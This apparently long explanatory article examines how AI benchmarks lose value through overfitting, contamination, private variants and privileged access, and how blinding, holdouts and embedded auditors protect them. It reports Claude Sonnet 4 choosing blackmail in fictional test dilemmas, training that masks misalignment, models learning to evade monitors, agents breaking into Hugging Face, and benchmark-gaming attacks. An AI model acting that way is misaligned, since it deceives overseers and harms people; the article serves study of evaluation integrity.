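Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the winner's average advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a typical correlation of 0.46 in one model family. In the example, that would reduce the advantage from 3.2 points to 2.3.

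Outsiders can partly correct for this luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a correction by repeatedly splitting a benchmark's tasks in half, ranking models on one half and checking them on the other. The correction removed most of the inflation in the winner's score. But correcting a score requires knowing how many versions competed, and as Yang and Chen point out, companies don't publish how many they tried in private. Many rankings are unreliable even without hidden versions. Yang and Chen found that 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to be statistically reliable.

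### Using old scores to build the next version

Overfitting can become much worse when a developer uses earlier scores to design the next entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a competitor submits 200 sets of random answers. She keeps the sets that score above 50%, about half of them. She then answers each question the way most of those sets did.

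Each set she keeps is slightly more often right than wrong, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. Her final entry will score about 60%, although she would still be guessing on any other questions. Submitting the best of the 200 random sets would have scored about 54%. With *k* entries and *n* questions, the attack inflates the score in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), whereas picking the best entry inflates it only in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*).

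A careful analyst can make the same mistake by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created data with 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the label the analyst was trying to predict. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data and checked each one on a held-out set of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from 500 of the attributes that passed was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out set, although no classifier could have done better than 50% on fresh data.

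### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. It then follows these rules:

- If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
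- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes it hard to work out anything about individual held-out cases from the answers. Suppose that the analyst asks *m* questions, wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, and accepts a probability β of failure. If *B* is the budget, the number of held-out cases required is roughly proportional to

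(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × √*B*

The first part is the amount of data needed to answer *m* questions if the analyst had fixed them all beforehand. It grows very slowly with *m*, so she can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal that she is overfitting. If four times as many questions reveal overfitting, she needs about twice as much data.

When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and she still built a good classifier when 20 of the attributes actually predicted the label. The threshold was 0.04, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to about four percentage points. The settings were looser than the mathematical guarantee requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover this result, and the evidence for it is one simulation.

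Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where competitors mainly need to know whether they have beaten their best score. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. If a new entry beats the competitor's previous best by more than that, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a one-point step, a score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries the competitor submits, so the published scores contain little information about the hidden answers.

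The Ladder weakens the random-answer attack because each new record makes the next one harder to set. The table compares the largest errors in the best published score.

| Method | Size of the largest error, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Publish every score | at least √(*k*/*n*) |
| The Ladder | at most (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) |
| The best that any method could guarantee | √(log *k* / *n*) |

Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size from the standard error of the difference between two entries. They tried it on 1,785 entries to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The ranking barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Competitors had hardly overfitted, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate ranking. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the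 proof and the simulated attack. A competitor can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Both methods protect the test set by telling the developer less than they could. Thresholdout withholds the held-out figure when it is close to the training figure, and the Ladder withholds any score that does not clearly beat the previous best. The developer therefore knows less about how good her latest version is and may abandon a small but real improvement, but whoever reads the final score can trust it more.

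Many leaderboards publish a separate score for every task. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that this can make a hidden test lose its value much faster, because an entry can be the best in many different ways. If users can weight the tasks as they like, the test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches the order of √*k*.

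Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks with thousands of random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two language models. The final entry was a majority vote of the promising routers, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, she saw the task scores of every router that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. The final router never came first on held-out questions, but it came first on the reused questions in 49% of trials with overall scores and in 95% with task scores. These were deliberate attacks with between 2,048 and 32,768 entries, and they do not know how often ordinary development causes the same damage.

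### Public benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Some heavily used tests have held up better than the theory would suggest. Researchers tested image classifiers for years on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. When another team built new test sets by the original methods, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new photographs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on the old tests also largely carried over to the new ones. If those improvements had come from overfitting, they should have mostly disappeared.

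A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions compared the public rankings, which competitors could see while they worked, with final rankings on separate data and found little severe overfitting. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, researchers who respond only to clear improvements behave as if the Ladder were already in place. Tests with many possible answers to each question are also harder to exploit than yes-or-no tests.

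This evidence is reassuring about people who compete on a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi warn that it may not extend to language models, whose developers track many task scores and have strong commercial reasons to come first.

### Private variants on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, of letting a few companies choose the best of many private results. Companies could test unreleased models under anonymous labels without publishing the scores. In March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants this way before it released Llama 4. It made one model public, which ranked second, according to the paper's conference abstract. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

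The researchers' simulation suggested that private testing could raise a score considerably, although the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

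LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and noted that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high on average. But the margins of about 20 points in the Cohere test imply a standard error closer to 10 points, which would give the best of 27 equal variants a gain of about 20 points.

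In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena also distinguished luck from real differences between variants. A benchmark should identify a variant that voters really prefer, while one that was only lucky will lose its advantage as new votes arrive. This answers the statistical complaint well, provided that the company releases the model it tested. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. New votes for that version would not have corrected readers who mistook it for the openly released one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it added the released version to the site.

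Private testing also gives companies conversations from Arena's users, which they can learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure how human voters would respond. The experiment still clearly shows a gain on one kind of test that did not carry over to another.

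As of late October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several private variants and sends them the results privately. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Its earlier rule applied only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that wants its score listed before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules address scores raised by luck and companies releasing a different model from the one tested. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time, but the policy does neither.

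### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored around 25% on it, while other general-purpose models scored below 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set.

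Critics asked whether o3's score was trustworthy and complained that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing of OpenAI's role. In a reply posted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch conceded that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians. It also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

That agreement does not cover every way a test can lose its value. A developer with the solutions can study which problems a model gets wrong and choose training methods accordingly, without training on any of the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not rule it out. Epoch was still preparing the holdout set when OpenAI announced o3's score.

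The holdout set has only 50 problems, so it can expose only a large exaggeration. If a model's true score is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 points. Epoch could easily tell 25% from 2%, but not from 20%. In early 2026, Our World in Data still noted that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### ARC-AGI's private sets and leaked coding problems

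The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for most people but have been hard for AI systems. The organisers divide the puzzles by who can see them.

| Set | Who can see the puzzles | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice and demonstration |
| Semi-private | The organisers, and companies whose models receive the puzzles over the internet | Testing commercial models |
| Private | The organisers only | Final ranking in the competition |

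*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that the semi-private puzzles could leak because the organisers have to send them to commercial models. The private set avoids this because the models are run where the puzzles are kept. Under the 2025 rules in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), competitors submitted programs that ran on Kaggle's servers without internet access. They saw their semi-private score after each entry but their private score only after the competition closed, so they could tune their programs to the semi-private puzzles but not to the private ones.

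Comparing scores on the different sets can reveal overfitting, but only if the test conditions match. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system solved 76.1% of the public evaluation puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. A restriction on data retention lowered the system's accuracy in the semi-private run, so the gap is not a reliable measure of overfitting.

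The third version of the test, released in March 2026, relies much more on secrecy. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reverses this balance, and its small public set is designed to leave out some of what the private sets contain.

Coding benchmarks are prone to *contamination*, which happens when test problems or their solutions end up in a model's training data. Many of the problems come from public programming contests, and people post solutions online. Suppose a model can solve half of all new problems but has memorised solutions to 20% of those in the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Developers may not intend the contamination or even know about it. One check is to compare the model's scores on problems published before and after its training data was collected.

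Organisers can also keep replacing the problems. *FrontierCS* (2025) notes that LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on competitive programming, updates its problems every quarter. But a new batch may be easier or harder than the last, which complicates comparisons over time.

### Training on cases like the test

Replacing the questions helps less if a developer has trained a model on close imitations of them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Anthropic's tests of model misbehaviour. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

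The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the model's ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits that used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

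Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. These conversations were quite unlike the test, in which the model itself faced the dilemma. About 3 million tokens of them improved the model's test results as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that imitated the test. The model trained on the conversations also did better on an older version of the company's broader alignment assessment. A low score on the original test was therefore better evidence of good behaviour when the training had not resembled the test.

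Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on imitation dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence than this comparison. Anthropic could see the problem only because it had audits that did not resemble the training data.

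### Faulty questions that outsiders cannot find

A serious drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In an open physics test, Yeadon and colleagues rejected 16 of the 99 official answers they reviewed. If a hidden test had the same share of wrong answers, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 84%, and its developers could not find out why. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the system would have to reproduce many of the official mistakes to reach it.

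An offline server keeps competitors from copying the questions, but everyone still has to trust the organisers about the answers. ARC Prize reduces the need for trust by testing its puzzles on people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers kept only ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved independently. A puzzle with a wrong official answer would be unlikely to pass this test. The method suits puzzles that ordinary people can solve, but FrontierMath would need expert mathematicians as reviewers, and each additional reviewer could leak the problems.

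A third-party host can run the test and publish the results without a stake in who wins. Epoch was such a host for FrontierMath, but the company with the most to gain still owned the questions. The host must also either ask a company to hand over its model or send the questions to the company's servers. Competitors in the ARC Prize contest agree to hand over their models, but a company may refuse to let a valuable model leave its own computers.

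Once a host has replaced its test questions, it can publish the old ones for outsiders to check. Outsiders could then estimate how many answers in the answer key were wrong and recalculate past scores. They still couldn't check the questions in use, but if the same people wrote both sets in the same way, the old error rate would be a reasonable guide to the new one.

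## Deciding who sees what, and when

A host can withhold test questions temporarily, publishing them after it has replaced them. Clinical trials and physics experiments have long delayed disclosure in this way. They also share some facts with one group but not another, so that an institution can act on a fact without showing it to everyone whose judgement it might distort.

### Data monitoring committees

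If a drug is harming the patients in a trial, somebody has to notice before the trial ends. The doctors running the trial can't compare the treatments without losing their blinding, so large trials often give this job to a *data monitoring committee*, a small group of doctors and statisticians who neither treat nor assess the patients. It usually works like this:

- Before the trial starts, the committee agrees with the sponsor (the company or public body paying for the trial) when it will look at the results and what would justify stopping.
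- For each look, a statistician who works apart from the investigators matches outcomes to treatments and sends the committee a confidential report.
- The committee may discuss matters such as recruitment with the sponsor, but it compares the treatments in private.
- It recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. If the trial continues, the investigators don't learn how the treatments compare.

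Medical researchers used to object that blinding the people who analyse a trial could endanger patients, because nobody would step in when something went wrong. In a 2015 interview with Stanford News, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun answered that a separate, unblinded team can watch for danger while the analysts stay blind.

Each additional look at a trial's results raises the risk of mistaking luck for a real effect. If a drug does nothing and a committee tests the accumulating results five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false success each time, the overall risk is about 14%. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence before they stop a trial early for success.

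The arrangement failed in LIGHT, a trial of a weight-loss drug's effect on the heart. A quarter of the way through, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on the placebo had suffered a heart attack or stroke or had died of cardiovascular disease. Regulators used these early figures when they approved the drug, so people at its maker, Orexigen, had seen them. In March 2015 the company made them public. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so the drug group had done worse in the second quarter of the trial, by 55 to 43. The trial's leaders ended it early, and doctors never got the reliable answer the full trial would have given.

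A committee that has seen all the data can also correct a sponsor that publishes only some of it. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told US health officials that it feared the company had used outdated figures, and the officials made the concern public. Within days AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%.

### Breaking the code in an emergency

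Sometimes a doctor needs to know what one patient in a trial has been taking. Suppose an unconscious woman arrives at a hospital, and she is in a trial of a blood thinner. A *code-break procedure* lets the doctor find out what she was given without unblinding the rest of the trial. He asks only if the answer would change her care. The request now usually goes to a computer system, which reveals her treatment and records who asked, when and why. The doctor doesn't tell the person who will later assess her which treatment she was given, and the trial's staff report the code-break.

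The procedure protects the patient and unblinds only one patient's record, provided each patient has a separate code. If every package marked "A" contains the drug, unblinding one patient in an emergency reveals the treatment of everyone with an "A" package. The sealed envelopes used in older trials didn't record who had looked inside, which is a good reason to use a computer system instead.

Legitimate code-breaks can also introduce bias. Doctors break the code mainly for patients who seem to be reacting badly, so if the drug causes such reactions, they will unblind more patients in the drug group than in the placebo group.

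### Masking the result in physics

A physicist measuring a quantity has to decide which data to discard and which corrections to make. If she can see the result as she works, she may look hard for mistakes until it matches her expectations, then stop. In *blind analysis*, she fixes the method before she sees the answer. A computer holds the real results but displays them with added noise, a constant shift or scrambled labels, according to Stanford News. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt the practice.

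At least two parties must take part. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* describes a data manager who masks the data and an analyst who chooses a plan before the manager reveals the outcome.

Physicists who search for a rare event often use a hidden signal box, which works only if they know in advance where in the data the event would appear. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, they hide everything in that region. They open the box only after they have fixed their rules for selecting data and estimated how many ordinary events would turn up in it by chance. They usually start with a box somewhat larger than necessary, so that they can still choose its final edges without seeing what is near them.

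When physicists make a precise measurement, they hide the number itself. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast a muon's spin turns in a magnetic field. A muon is a particle like the electron, but heavier. An earlier experiment had differed from the theoretical prediction by 2.4 parts per million, so everyone knew the two values that the new result would be compared with.

The experiment hid its result twice. The clock that timed the detectors ran slower than its nominal 40 MHz by a secret amount, between 25 and 75 parts per million (*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, 2026). Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency (*Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment*, 2022). Staff locked the clock away from the experimenters, and Fermilab scientists from outside the experiment checked it every week (*Alignment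 of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment*, 2020).

Each analysis team also added its own hidden shift. The team typed in a phrase, and a program converted it into a shift that the team never saw, usually within 24 parts per million of zero. The team could therefore see that a correction had moved its result by, say, 0.2 parts per million, but not whether the result was close to the theoretical value.

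*Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how the experiment removed these masks in stages. Once every team had finished its analysis and estimated its errors, they all switched to a common hidden shift. They could then compare results and look for mistakes without knowing the answer. The collaboration removed the common shift and the clock's offset only after its final decision to publish.

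The physicist Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that such precautions cost more than they are worth. He takes his examples from a 2005 review by Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman, who support blind analysis. One particle experiment, KTeV, displayed

hidden value = (±1 × true value) + *C*

and kept both the sign and the constant *C* secret. Without the sign, the physicists couldn't tell whether a correction had raised or lowered the result, and they had to reveal it early to assess their errors properly. In an experiment on gravity, a group at Irvine in California finished its blind analysis and then improved it, but still published the unimproved result first.

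Golub also cites a team that missed a particle decay because it trusted an earlier experiment, which had put the decay's rate below one in a million. After hearing that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had seen a much stronger signal, the team looked in the right place and found the decay immediately. But the account doesn't mention anyone hiding the data. The team's expectations had kept it from looking, a problem blind analysis is supposed to solve.

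Golub's argument is stronger when he questions how common bias is in physics. In the history of four quantities that Klein and Roodman examined, new measurements agreed better with earlier averages than with today's accepted values. Bias could explain this, but so could errors shared by measurements made with the older techniques, since the large jumps in measured values coincided with much more accurate techniques.

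Physicists also disagree about what to do when somebody finds a mistake after the unmasking. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) counts an analysis as fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the result without changing any step. MacCoun would allow more analysis if researchers label it "post-blind" and treat it as less credible. His rule seems better, because readers can compare the blind result with the corrected one, and nobody has to defend a known error.

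### The case for giving auditors more access

Missing information often hinders someone searching an AI model for unknown faults more than biasing information does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes kinds of access by what an auditor receives. With black-box access, she can only send the model messages and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the words the model might write next. With white-box access, she can read the model's weights and activations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, records and results of the company's own tests.

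They mainly argue that a limited number of questions can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, she can only collect replies and look for examples. With white-box access, she can test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, that is better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers. She would have to try more than a simple probe, though, because the small network that Fel and colleagues studied kept using information that linear probes could hardly detect.

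Later experiments have supported some kinds of access more than others. In the auditing games, access to training data and permission to train the model further seemed to help, while the evidence for interpretability tools is more mixed. Black-box tests are still necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them the minimum for an audit, partly because they work on any model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than stronger access.

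An auditor could leak the model or the company's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting her run tests on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having her develop the tests on mock versions of the model and data. She could also work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts could bind her to confidentiality, as they bind financial auditors.

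Leaks are a real danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported two security incidents from 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained, but called both incidents near-misses.

### Embedded assessors in late 2026

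When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR was receiving access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

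Earlier reviewers had less access and weaker rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, although it was published five days after the announcement. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication, though it did neither.

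OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important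 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that they shouldn't have to, and that outside scientists should be able to form their own view from the published evidence. Those scientists could then also tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible. Her own team's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

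### Bias in the assessor and leaks into training

An assessor with an employee's access learns many things that an outside tester wouldn't. The table separates facts that might distort her judgement from facts that could spoil a test if they reached the model's training.

| Fact | Could it bias the assessor? | Could it spoil a test by reaching training? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Yes, if she is scoring its answers | No |
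| The company's own verdict on the model | Yes, because it may narrow her search | No |
| Her private test questions | No | Yes, because the company could tune the model to them |
| A monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning | Yes, if she has yet to judge the same reasoning | Yes, because the model could learn to evade the monitor |
| Training data and methods | Less, because she can check them herself | No, because the company already has them |

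The hardest decision is whether and when to show auditors the company's own findings. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see them so that auditors can run tests the company hasn't. But auditors may then do less testing of their own, as the agents in AuditBench did when they had summaries of earlier tests. An auditor can get most of the benefit of both the company's findings and independent testing by writing down her first findings before she reads the company's, as in linear sequential unmasking.

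An assessor has to protect private test questions from the company itself. If she writes them on the company's equipment, she has to trust its staff to keep them out of training. The graders that accidentally received chains of thought show that a policy alone doesn't guarantee this. She could keep the questions elsewhere, along with any probe she wants to hold out of training. The model may still have to run on the company's servers, so she should assume a question is no longer secret once she has used it.

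Disclosing training methods raises a different problem, because competitors would like to know them. A duty of confidentiality on the auditor addresses this, so competition is no reason to hide the methods from the auditor.

An embedded assessor may also come to like the people she works with or worry about losing her access, and no disclosure schedule can prevent this. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one motive for leniency.

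### Secrecy that protects only the developer

Developers can use the arguments for blinding as a respectable excuse for hiding embarrassing facts. Casper and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to limit access, because an audit may expose poor performance or careless management and lead to legal liability. When Google lobbied over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that other ways of checking an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, would always be better than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if testing outputs were better, an auditor could do that and read the source code too.

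A developer who says that disclosure would harm an evaluation should be able to say whose judgement or behaviour it would change, and when the danger will pass. A model's name can sway a judge until she has recorded her verdict, and test questions need protection until the host retires them. Neither risk justifies keeping the information secret permanently, or hiding it from an auditor who isn't judging those answers. Nor does this reasoning justify the secrecy about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems could have known about the funding without making the benchmark any easier.

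Some redactions are harder to judge. Withholding research methods that could speed up other developers may make the world safer, but it also protects the company's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, even when the company is sincere.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

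The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt, from which a competitor would have learned very little. The difference also mattered to METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers know about the discrepancy only because an outsider had read both versions and could publish.

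Several safeguards make this kind of abuse harder:

- **A third party holds the key.** The developer then can't open it early or lose it, though the third party needs income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer.
- **The parties fix a date of disclosure in advance.** A developer can ask for more time, but it has to ask publicly and give a reason.
- **The key-holder records who saw what, and when.** Outsiders can later check whether a judge knew a model's name before she voted. The record can't capture a conversation in a corridor.
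- **Somebody other than the developer rules on disputed redactions.** Casper and colleagues propose a similar process for disputes over an auditor's requests for access.

A developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a sealed document, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the text. When the developer releases the document, anyone can check it against the code to confirm that the text is unchanged.

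### A worked disclosure schedule

In a made-up example, a company wants to release a chatbot that answers medical questions. It needs to know whether the new model is better than the old one and whether the new one behaves dangerously. An independent institute writes 400 questions and keeps the key showing which model produced each answer. Doctors judge the answers, and an outside auditor examines the new model. The company may later train the model further with the same grader as before.

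| Who | Before the verdict | After the verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The question, relevant medical sources and two unlabelled answers | The models' names and the reference answers | A name could sway her, and a reference answer could replace her own check of the reasoning |
| Auditor | The weights, chains of thought and training records, then the company's own findings once she has filed her first report | The judges' verdicts and the key | She needs evidence to find faults, but the company's conclusions could narrow her search |
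| Grader | Training tasks and the model's final answers | The same, with no test questions or audit findings | Whatever affects its score can change the model |
| Public | The plan, the standard for passing, the number of versions entered and the date of disclosure | The results and a list of redactions, then the questions once the institute retires them | An early plan stops the company from moving the standard, but early questions would let developers tune to them |

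Halfway through, a doctor reports an answer that recommends a lethal dose. The old model is already in use, so the institute checks the key for that one answer and finds that the old model wrote it. It warns the company's safety staff and records the disclosure. The doctor continues without learning which model wrote the answer.

After the judges finish, the institute opens the key. One judge then sees that a reference answer is out of date. The institute keeps the original result and publishes a corrected one beside it, labelled as a later analysis.

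The company next asks for two redactions. The auditor has found a prompt that makes the model ignore its safety rules, and the company wants to withhold it for 90 days while it fixes the fault. The institute agrees, because the danger is specific and the delay is temporary. The company also wants to remove the auditor's finding that a grader had been reading the model's chain of thought. The institute refuses, because nobody could use that fact to attack the model, and readers need it to decide how far to trust the model's written reasoning.

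The schedule depends on the company declaring how many versions it tested. The doctors' verdicts would look the same even if the company had privately tried 30 versions on similar questions and entered only the best. The auditor can check the declaration against the training records, so she needs to see those records before the institute publishes the result.
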